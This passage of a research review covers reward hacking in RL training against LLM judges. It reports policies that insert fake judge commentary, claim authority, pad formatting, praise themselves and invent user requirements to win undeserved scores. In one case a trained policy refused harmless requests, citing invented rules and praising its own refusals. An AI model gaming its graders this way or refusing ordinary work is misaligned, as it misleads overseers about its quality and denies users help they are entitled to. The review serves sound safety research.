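Wang found weaker transfer. Wrong answers that fooled the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge were hardly better than ordinary wrong answers at fooling a 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, with fooled fractions of 0.05 and −0.18 for the two policies. Answers learned against the two larger Qwen judges did somewhat better, at 0.07 to 0.36. One plausible reason is that a weak judge misses errors that a slightly better one would catch, while a stronger judge misses only errors that are hard for any judge to detect. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

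### A larger policy

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) used far more capable models. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the problems resembled those on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. The judge could reason at length and graded each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of votes in favor. The paper mainly studies training in which a second player criticizes the solution, but its baseline trains the policy against the judge without a critic.

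This baseline showed the rise and fall missing from Wang's and Zhou's results. The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's 66.7%, climbed to 72.6%, and then fell while its reward kept rising. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%. At its peak, the judge-trained policy had made more than half of that gain, and a developer with an answer key could have stopped training there.

The policy also learned to manipulate the judge by using authoritative language, declaring problems flawed, and inserting text written to look like the judge's own commentary. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained this fake commentary. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, so a judge's ability to reason offers little protection if the policy can get it to reason less.

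Kenton and colleagues also tried pairwise judging, the format used to compute a judged win rate. The policy exploited the pairwise judge faster than the one that graded single solutions, because the pairwise judge chose solutions for reasons other than correctness.

### The gap or the judge

There are two accounts of what determines the speed of exploitation. The first is that it depends on the capability gap, meaning how far the judge is ahead of or behind the policy. Kenton and colleagues write that the problem gets worse "precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", and in a model of oversight by Engels and colleagues (2025), which Wang cites, success also depends on the gap. The second account is that the speed depends on the judge's own accuracy, whatever policy it faces.

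When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, the policy exploited it faster. This result fits both accounts, since a weaker judge is less accurate and also less capable relative to the policy.

To separate them, an experimenter needs pairings in which the judge has a large lead but poor accuracy, or the reverse. Wang measured the judge's lead as

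$$\text{gap} = \log\frac{\mathrm{AUC}}{1-\mathrm{AUC}} - \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

where a is the policy's accuracy before training. For the smaller policy and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the gap is 1.69 − (−0.71) = 2.40. For the larger policy and the 7-billion-parameter judge, it is 1.49. If a bigger lead gives more protection, the first judge should have held out at least as long. The policy fooled it 2.6 times sooner, at step 17 instead of step 45. A second pair of this kind, also chosen in advance, came out the same way, at 14 steps against 23.

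Those two cases are counterexamples to the gap account, at least where the judge is stronger than the policy. But across all 12 pairings, Wang could not show that the judge's AUC predicted either the final fooled fraction or onset better than the gap did. The final fooled fraction correlated at −0.69 with AUC (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14) and at −0.30 with the gap. Onset correlated at 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the gap, and both intervals include zero.

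More runs of the same pairings wouldn't help much. There were only two policies, and in Wang's formula the gap is the judge's transformed AUC minus a constant for each policy. Among pairings with the same policy, the gap and the AUC therefore rank the judges identically. The 12 pairings also share judges and policies, so they contain less information than 12 independent pairings. The case that worries Kenton and colleagues, a policy that overtakes its judge, is almost absent. Wang's only judge smaller than its policy solved the problems about as well as the policy did, and it came from a different model generation.

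AUC also depends on the policy being judged. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had an AUC of 0.84 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.81 on the larger one's, presumably because a better policy makes subtler mistakes. An explanation based on the judge's AUC therefore already partly reflects the gap between judge and policy. AUC also leaves much of the variation unexplained. The Llama 3B and Qwen3 0.6B judges had the same AUC of 0.70 on the larger policy, but onset came at 34 steps for one and 18 for the other. At 7 to 8 billion parameters, the final fooled fraction against the smaller policy was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2.

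Wang tried to forecast results for three new judges before training against them. AUC correctly predicted the order of their final fooled fractions and a more elaborate predictor did not, but a random guess would order three judges correctly one time in six.

A judge's accuracy before training may also be the wrong thing to measure. *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?* (Ji, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that searched medical literature and answered questions.

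### Which mistakes carry over to new questions

A policy could also raise its reward by memorizing, for each training question, a wrong answer that the judge happens to accept. This would do little damage outside those questions. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* tested this possibility in 814 runs with policies of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which answered short factual questions or said "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" ½. Training included a KL penalty.

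The policies mostly memorized wrong answers that their own judges accepted. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. One artificial grader accepted wrong answers according to an arbitrary rule with no pattern to learn. After training, it accepted 83 to 85% of its policy's wrong answers to training questions and 35 to 36% on new ones, the rate expected by chance. Training with the lenient judge still did harm, because the policy never learned to admit ignorance. Llama 3.1 8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions after this training, compared with 11 after training on the answer key.

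In Wang's experiment, exploitation did carry over to new problems: acceptance of held-out answers rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. The difference may be due to the type of question, since a wrong capital city answers only one question, while a confident solution that skips a step can be written for any word problem. The factual experiments support this explanation, because training against a grader that rewarded long answers led to longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. But the KL penalty, the larger policies and the option to abstain could also have contributed.

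When a judge was too strict about a whole category of questions, that error also carried over to the trained model. At a high threshold, one judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. After training, Llama refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this type that it had previously got right. It still knew most of the capitals, since it answered 94% of the refused questions correctly when the experimenters blocked the words "I don't know".

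They then set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and changed nothing else. With a grader about as lenient as the answer key, the refusal rate went from 5% to 90%. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate did not reveal the problem. Twelve verdicts among 750 questions would also be easy to miss in a validation set.

### A judge with a narrower job

Training a policy with an LLM judge sometimes works well. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model explained why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action. A program could determine exactly which features of the situation mattered, so it could score the reasons in every explanation as well as the final decision. The model scored 0.73 before training. Training on the exact score raised this to an average of 0.87 over two runs, and training with an LLM judge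 raised it to 0.865.

This is a counterexample, but it comes from a single run, and the judge had an easy task. It only had to list the features that an explanation mentioned. The exact program did the rest, so the judge never had to decide whether a reason was correct.

Arunkumar and colleagues also show that a model can exploit a scorer that isn't an LLM. One simple scoring rule checked only whether the cited reasons were enough to determine the decision, with no penalty for irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite nearly everything, and the rule's score reached 0.94 while the exact score fell to 0.67.

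### A judge that had the answer

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case in which giving the judge a reference answer wasn't enough, even though comparing two short texts should be much easier than judging without one. Su trained four models with GRPO on four mixtures of rewards, for 16 runs in all. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several sources, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the correct one.

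For about 400 steps nothing unusual happened. Then judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps. In a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% of the answers correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. (Su doesn't explain why judged accuracy in this sample is so far below the training curve.) Text matching, the gold measure here, can miss a correct paraphrase, but the untrained model scored 8.0% on it, so there is no sign that the policy had learned any facts. Grading the same answers five times gave nearly identical results, which rules out random variation in the judge's grading as the explanation.

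The policy had switched to long, heavily formatted answers with headers, bullet points and sections of invented context. In Soumik's test on fixed answers, GPT-4o had shown the weakest preference for markdown of the five judges, with a bias of 0.10, so it would have seemed the safest choice on formatting. However, that test compared answers in pairs, while Su's judge graded one answer at a time against a reference.

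To isolate the effect of formatting, Su asked GPT-4o to restructure answers from several models without changing their content, then graded them again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Su reports that the exploiting policy gained little because its answers already had the preferred style. Its gain was small in three of its four tests, but in the fourth its score rose by 10 points, about as much as the other models' scores. GPT-4o may also have added correct facts while rewriting. Su gives no reference matches for the rewritten answers, so the 12-point rise on SimpleQA is best read as an upper estimate of the effect of formatting alone.

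Su switched to a much shorter judging prompt and has not seen the problem in many runs since. The new prompt may well be better, but the old one failed in only one of 16 runs, and at that rate another 16 runs would have no failures about 36% of the time.

The other experiments ended too early to show an exploit that takes 400 steps to appear. Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, and the factual-question runs lasted 120.

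## Experiments that predict which flaw is exploited first

The math experiments showed that a policy often finds a judge's mistakes, but they gave no way to predict which mistake it would find. A list of the judge's known weaknesses isn't enough to predict this either, as Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) discovered by accident in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on math problems with a checking program, and a small judge rechecked every answer the program rejected. One judge was an ordinary reasoning model. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on answer checking, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62.

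The policy exploited the fine-tuned judge, which was the better of the two. After about 450 training iterations, the policy was collecting rewards for single symbols and gibberish, and its true reward, as graded by GPT-4o, fell steeply. Training against the original judge went well, although in a separate test that judge also accepted a bare symbol as the answer to 24% of problems, compared with 30% for the fine-tuned judge.

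### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, argue that the missing factor is the policy. Training can reinforce a flaw only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore base their predictions on exposure, which they count per training step of N answers:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \mathrm{FPR}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that show the flaw, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it.

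In one of their runs, 2.13% of the starting policy's answers only claimed, in an authoritative tone, that the answer was correct. The judge accepted this on 61% of problems. At 256 answers per step, the exposure is 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.33, or about three expected undeserved rewards per step. A fake explanation fooled the same judge 90% of the time, but the policy wrote one in only 0.59% of its answers, for an exposure of about 1.4. Testing the judge alone would have made the fake explanation look like the bigger danger, but the policy exploited the authoritative claim, starting at step 60.

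### Planting flaws in the policy

Lyu and colleagues worked with 14 families of flawed answers, including gibberish, bare symbols, fake system messages and one-word verdicts. Huang and colleagues had catalogued 13 of them. The 14th, an opening phrase with no reasoning after it, came from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

The policy, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never wrote such answers. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers belonged to any of the 14 families, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have given an exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore planted the flaws by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with flawed ones. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and the shares rotated across three starting policies so that every family appeared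 at every share. This made a flaw's frequency unrelated to how readily a judge accepted it.

Before training, they tested one fixed example of each family on seven judges and 471 problems, and sampled each starting policy to measure how often it produced each flaw. The judges had 0.5 to 35 billion parameters and were given the reference answer.

The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four combined four judges, two levels of problem difficulty and three seeds. Nine used the other three judges to see whether the results carried over, and three were controls with no planted flaws. Evaluations were ten steps apart. Onset was the first of two consecutive evaluations in which the share of wrong but accepted answers from one family was at least 5 percentage points higher than at the start.

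### Which flaw came first

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first flaw exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of the judge's false-positive rate and the policy's propensity. That flaw also had the highest false-positive rate in six of these runs and the highest propensity in two. In five, it ranked first on neither factor.

Twelve out of twelve is a strong result, but these runs share three starting policies, so they aren't twelve independent tests. Six more runs help because each had its own starting policy. Lyu and colleagues planted only two flaws in each run, together affecting 3 to 3.8% of the examples, and chose pairs for which exposure and one of the two factors gave different predictions. They recorded their predictions before training, and all six were right. The table shows one run for each pair.

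| Judge | Planted flaw | Share of policy's answers | Judge accepts | Exposure | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| | Fake explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | None |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Bare symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| | Empty opening phrase | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Fake explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
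| | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | None |

Exposure has a smaller lead over the false-positive rate in predicting whether the policy will exploit a flaw at all. Over the 24 core runs, exposure separated exploited from unexploited flaws with an AUC of 0.974, compared with 0.937 for the false-positive rate alone. Most of the flaws that a judge rejects are harmless whatever the policy does, and testing the judge is enough to rule those out.

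The judge's ordinary accuracy did not predict exploitation (AUC 0.379). Accuracy is one number per judge, so it can't rank that judge's flaws, and it is measured on normal answers, where these flaws rarely occur. Lyu and colleagues included both of Huang's judges. The fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate, and the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The original was 93.3% accurate, and the policy exploited it in one. Fine-tuning had raised the share of problems on which the judge accepted a bare symbol from 13% to 63%, which increased that flaw's exposure.

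Four more runs repeated earlier ones with one flaw blocked by a rule. Blocking the flaw with the highest false-positive rate didn't change which one the policy exploited first. Blocking the flaw that the policy had exploited first in the earlier run delayed the first exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, and the policy then exploited a different flaw.

### When exploitation starts

Before onset, each winning flaw in the main runs had collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers. If a policy needs a roughly fixed number of rewards to adopt a flaw, then doubling the exposure should halve the wait. The data come close to this. The fitted relation between onset step t and exposure x is

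$$t \approx \frac{281}{x^{1.03}}$$

For the exposure of 3.33 above, the formula predicts onset at step 82, with a 90% window from 44 to 153, and the actual onset was step 60. In all six runs with two planted flaws, onset fell inside the run's window but came early, at 62 to 73% of the predicted step. Each reward makes the flaw more common, so rewards arrive faster than the starting exposure implies, and in these runs this speedup was greater than in the main runs.

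The formula also comes from one training recipe. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 runs on coding problems with known loopholes in the tests and found that cheating doesn't always take over sooner in a policy that cheats more at the start. The onset also depended on the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, and it varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. The paper's simulator learns from ten runs of a small model and predicts the median onset for new recipes with a larger model. Its typical error was 11%, compared with 24% for estimates from five real runs of the target recipe. None of these runs used an LLM judge, but the results are a good reason not to apply the number 281 to another setup.

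Exposure describes the starting policy, so it can't predict what happens after the first flaw has spread. Exposure and the false-positive rate ranked the two planted flaws differently in four runs. In three of those, the second flaw's onset came 10, 20 or 130 steps after the first's, and it had replaced the first by step 300. GRPO rewards an answer for scoring above its group's average. At the start, most answers are honest attempts that often fail, so an answer using almost any flaw the judge accepts scores above average. Once claims of authority fill the group, the average acceptance rate is about 61%, and a fake explanation that the judge accepts 90% of the time beats that. In every run where one flaw replaced another, the later flaw had the higher false-positive rate.

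A takeover also requires the policy to keep producing the second flaw. In the worked example, the policy had stopped producing fake explanations before they could benefit, so claims of authority remained dominant.

### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The starting model had solved the hard problems once or twice in eight tries and the easy ones five to seven times. In runs with planted flaws, the policy exploited a flaw in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. Some flaws didn't spread on easy problems even with exposures as high as 9.4.

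The GRPO formula explains most of this. With pass-or-fail rewards and a group of eight, let q be the share of answers that the judge accepts. An accepted answer then gets the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The factor of 7/8 comes from using the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger than the version in the earlier GRPO example. Suppose the policy fails a hard problem seven times and the judge accepts one flawed answer. Then q is 1/8 and the flawed answer gets +2.47. On an easy problem with five accepted correct answers, q is 6/8 and the same flawed answer gets +0.54. Averaged over the first ten steps, the judges that could be fooled accepted 19 to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61 to 67% of answers to easy ones. At those rates, an accepted exploit is worth about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem.

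*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) criticized GRPO's division by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Removing that division would leave the gate in place. The advantages would still be about 0.8 on hard problems and 0.36 on easy ones, because most of the difference comes from subtracting the group's average.

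That subtraction also makes some flaws unprofitable. A flaw that the judge accepts 61% of the time is far above average on hard problems, but on easy ones it is no better than an honest attempt, so training has no reason to favor it. Lyu and colleagues tried a score that takes this into account:

$$\hat p\,\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}$$

where $q_0$ is the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy's answers. Its AUC was 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure. It also helps explain exposure's one failed prediction in the four runs with a blocked flaw. Exposure had favored a fake system message that the judge accepted on 30% of problems, barely above the average of 26%, and it never spread. The score was a secondary analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

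The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, and no run separated the effect of source from that of difficulty. The gate does not protect against every kind of error either. The larger policy in Wang's grade-school math runs already solved about half its training problems, and it still learned to fool all five of its judges with ordinary wrong answers. Difficulty may also matter before training begins. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most of the five models tested cheated more often as text games got harder, without any training. A policy like that would start training with a higher exposure on hard tasks.

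### Runs without planted flaws

In the three control runs, the policy trained on hard problems against the most vulnerable judge and exploited no flaw in 300 steps. In a separate check against Huang's fine-tuned judge, an unplanted policy produced 5 flawed answers in 76,800 and exploited none of them. Exposure has therefore succeeded as a predictor only for policies that were taught to misbehave, in most cases with about a quarter of their fine-tuning examples.

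These quiet runs fit the theory, but they don't show that a policy without planted flaws is safe. At an exposure of 0.03, the fitted formula would put onset around step 10,000, far outside the data. Huang's policy had no planted flaws, and onset took about 450 iterations. Zhao and colleagues discovered the empty opening phrase when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge had 72 billion parameters and a reference answer, yet the policy's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens of introduction with no solution. When they tested the judge on a set of general questions, it accepted three such phrases 67 to 71% of the time.

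Flaws can also get into fine-tuning data by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and let them edit the program that checked the solution. Six of eight off-the-shelf models never learned to cheat during training. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on all the solutions from a stronger model that passed the check. About 1.2% of these passed because the stronger model had cheated. In later training, two of the six cheated in 80 to 90% of their answers at the peak, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero. When the dataset size was fixed, a larger share of cheated solutions led to earlier cheating. A test program isn't an LLM judge, but this result makes a planted share of 3% look fairly realistic.

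Measuring exposure is difficult when a flaw is this rare. Before any planting, all 14 families together made up about one in 9,200 of the policy's answers, so a sample of 4,000 would contain none of them about 65% of the time. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to estimate such rates by supplying the start of the model's reasoning, using text that leads toward an exploit, and then correcting for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself. Early estimates were too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000. The trend in the estimates did predict which exploits would take hold, but the test mostly involved distinguishing a model fine-tuned on exploits from models that weren't, and it used no reinforcement learning.

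### CHERRL: planting a bias in the judge

Open-ended tasks have no answer key, so it's hard to tell when a policy has started to exploit the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by adding a bias of their own. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores each answer against a rubric and another checks for a single irrelevant feature. The policy's reward is

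$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise. The policy sees only the total, but the researchers can follow both parts. Both judges are copies of Qwen3.5-27B, and the policy is Qwen3-4B.

A "clean" score contains no added bonus, but it still reflects the judge's original biases. At 24 sampled training steps, the judge's scores differed from the researchers' own by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the clean score is a reasonable but imperfect gold measure.

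The researchers tested four features (certain words, a well-wishing tone, self-praise and a fixed layout) on two datasets, one about following instructions and one about health questions, for a total of eight settings. Onset required the average bonus to reach a threshold and, at the same time, the feature to appear in a large enough share of the top-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and reported the most common result.

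| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

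In the other two settings, tone on instructions and layout on health questions, the policy never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues suspect that it produced the rewarded tone and layout too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them.

Exploitation lowered performance on tasks like those in training. After training on instructions with the self-praise bonus, the policy scored 23.7 on a separate instruction test, compared with 33.3 after training without a bonus. Its judged score on Arena-Hard was 10.5 with the bonus and 8.5 without. That 2-point difference is within the sampling error for 500 prompts, but the judged score did not reflect the nearly 10-point drop on the instruction test.

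### Discoverability and exploitability

Wang and colleagues use "discoverability" for how soon a policy finds a bias. They link it to the odds ratio in the table, which compares how common the feature is among successful and unsuccessful answers in the first 60 steps:

$$\mathrm{OR} = \frac{f_{\text{success}}/(1-f_{\text{success}})}{f_{\text{failure}}/(1-f_{\text{failure}})}$$

Suppose 10% of successful answers and 17% of unsuccessful ones contain self-praise. The odds ratio is (10/90)/(17/83), or 0.54. A ratio of 1 means the feature has no association with success, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in unsuccessful answers. A feature that is more common in successful answers gets some reinforcement when ordinary good answers are rewarded, so the policy should find the bonus sooner.

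The two self-praise runs fit this idea well, and the rank correlation between odds ratio and onset across the six settings is −0.83. With six points, a correlation that strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The pattern weakens when the bonus changes. Wang and colleagues reran two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the relation still held. But with both bonuses, the fixed layout had a higher odds ratio than the rewarded words on health questions and a much later onset (step 316 against 133 at 0.3, and 262 against 70 at 1.0). The odds ratio seems to identify a feature that clashes with good work, but it doesn't reliably predict the order in which the other features are exploited.

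Self-praise can also appear quickly. *AdvancedIF* (2025) describes training a model with a rubric judge and no planted flaws. Early in the experiments, the model began adding statements that its response met every requirement.

"Exploitability" is how fast a feature spreads after the policy has found it. The spread is usually fast. On health questions, the share of answers with the rewarded words rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps. The fixed layout, however, took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, whatever the size of the bonus. When asked to produce each feature, the untrained policy managed the layout 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. Difficulty is a plausible reason for the layout's slow spread, though the evidence comes from one unusual feature out of four.

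### Comparing the two predictors

Each study defines onset differently, so the step numbers aren't comparable. Lyu's onset is a 5-point rise in wrong answers that the judge accepts. CHERRL's comes later, when the feature already appears in 15 to 30% of the top-scoring answers, and Deng and colleagues wait until half of all answers involve cheating. Wang's math runs, with onsets between steps 13 and 49, used the fooled fraction. The definition matters most when a flaw spreads slowly. In CHERRL's layout run, the feature reached 20% of answers at step 171, but the reported onset is step 301, and the strictest thresholds give step 443.

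The predictors also disagree about Lyu's planted flaws, an important case. Answers that exploit these flaws contain no real attempt at the problem, so the flaws never accompany success and their odds ratio is zero. By CHERRL's rule they should be the slowest to spread, yet the policy exploited some of them by step 40. Exposure has no term for the true quality that an answer loses by including the flaw, which can matter when a feature is added to a real answer. If self-praising answers score 0.2 below average on the clean rubric, a bonus of 0.5 leaves them only 0.3 ahead.

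Both results make sense if the policy's adoption of a flaw depends on how often it produces the flaw and how far the total reward then exceeds the group's average. Lyu's adjusted score measures this for pass-or-fail verdicts. In CHERRL the bonus is the same for every feature, so differences should come from the feature's starting frequency and its effect on the clean score. The odds ratio reflects only the effect on the clean score. Wang and colleagues also point to frequency, attributing the lack of exploitation in two settings to the features being too rare.

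The two measures also differ in how much warning they give. Lyu and colleagues recorded exposure before training began. CHERRL's odds ratio needs the first 60 steps of the run, and the policy exploited the tone bonus eight steps later, at step 68.

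## Training experiments on open-ended tasks

Essays, medical answers and research plans have no answer key, so most researchers use a stronger LLM judge or a panel of them as the gold measure. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's score falls, the policy has probably learned to exploit errors that only the training judge makes. If both scores rise, the answers may be better, or the policy may be exploiting errors that both judges make. Human readers can often distinguish these two cases, but few experiments have used them.

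### Small judges that copy a larger one

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, as the gold judge. It gave scores from 0 to 9 to answers to many kinds of instructions, and they used about 164,000 of those scores to fine-tune smaller Qwen3 models as judges. The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, gave a score immediately. The reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and were then trained with GRPO, which rewarded them for matching its scores.

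They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B policies against these judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold judge scored each policy's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

Every policy trained on a non-reasoning judge eventually exploited it. Most reached the training judge's maximum score of 9, while the gold score peaked and then fell, as in Gao's curves. A larger judge generally raised the peak and delayed the fall, but no judge size prevented it. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy. All four runs ended in the same kind of exploitation as the run without a penalty.

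With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold score kept climbing, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. Anyone looking only at the two curves would have concluded that reasoning judges solve the problem.

However, the Llama policy trained on the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests, justified each refusal with an invented rule, and added text praising the refusal. Liu and colleagues checked 100 outputs by hand and consistently found this pattern. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores even though its prompt already included an instruction to mark down answers crafted to score well. Rewriting the prompt to target this trick didn't help.

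### Agreement with the gold judge was a poor guide

Before training any policy, Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, scaled here so that 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
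| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, imitates gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, imitates gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasons but never saw gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasons but never saw gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
| 8B, imitates short reasoning (43 tokens on average) | 79.9 | Low |
| 8B, imitates medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Mixed |

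The 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics had the highest agreement, but the policy trained with it still got a low gold score. The two 4-billion-parameter judges differed by less than a point in agreement, yet the policies trained with them got very different gold scores.

One plausible explanation is that a judge trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning also learns its blind spots, so an answer that fools the trained judge will often fool the gold judge too. A judge that learned to reason on its own has different blind spots, and the gold judge can detect answers that exploit them. Liu and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they found that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential for a high gold score. The imitation also has to be good enough, since the gold score still declined with the 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge, though less than with the non-reasoning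 judge of the same size.

If this explanation is right, a close match between the training judge and the evaluation judge makes exploitation harder to notice. A developer who stopped training when the gold score fell would have caught the failures that arose from training with non-reasoning judges but missed the refusals.

### A held-out judge that was fooled too

Liu and colleagues then tested the refusing policy on Arena-Hard v2, which uses different prompts, a pairwise format and a different judge, GPT-4.1. On the benchmark's 250 creative writing prompts, the policy scored 89.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash, with an interval from about 87% to 91%. Although the policy was an 8-billion-parameter model that declined to write, it scored just below OpenAI's o3 (92.4%) and level with DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%).

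If readers would nearly always prefer a real story to a refusal, the true win rate was close to zero and the judged win rate was almost 90 points too high. That gap would be nearly the largest possible under the accounting identity for pass-or-fail judging.

These scores include Arena-Hard's style control, which raised the policy's creative writing score from 85.6% to 89.6%, so length and formatting don't explain the policy's advantage.

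The policy did worse on the 500 "hard" prompts, mostly software and math problems, scoring 39.1% against o3-mini. But when Liu and colleagues trained another Llama policy against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, second only to o3 on both. Without style control, it scored 99.2% and 97.2%. In its outputs, this policy invented requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as the user's.

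This result has some limits. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another company might have been harder to exploit. The two Qwen policies scored lower on Arena-Hard. The exploit also took a lot of training, so a short pilot run would have missed it. Each step used at least 1,024 graded answers, so the jump came after more than 700,000 of them, whereas onset in Wang's math runs took at most a few thousand at the looser threshold.

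### Rubric credit that a stronger panel rejects

A rubric judge gives a separate verdict on each criterion, so experimenters can see which criteria it misjudged. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI used this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (gpt-oss-120b, Liu's gold judge). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 provided the gold measure.

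On the untrained policy's answers, the weak judge wrongly credited 10% of all medical criteria and 20% of all science criteria, by the panel's majority vote. The strong judge wrongly credited about 5% in both fields. (These are shares of all criteria, so they are lower than false-positive rates.)

To follow what training was adding, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each checkpoint with the one 25 steps earlier and defined

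$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. Suppose the judge newly credits criteria worth 40 points between steps 100 and 125, and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 18 of those points. The exploitation rate is then 18/40, or 45%. This is a conservative estimate because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel member accepts it.

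With the weak judge, it rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, did not prevent the rise in medicine under the weak judge. They also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

The exploitation rate can rise even if a policy isn't getting better at fooling the judge, because once genuine improvements run out, mistakes make up a larger share of new credit. The rate therefore needs to be read alongside the scores. In the weak-judge medical run, the training judge's score kept rising, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

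HealthBench, a set of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same pattern. GPT-4.1 did the grading.

| Step | Trained with weak judge | Trained with strong judge |
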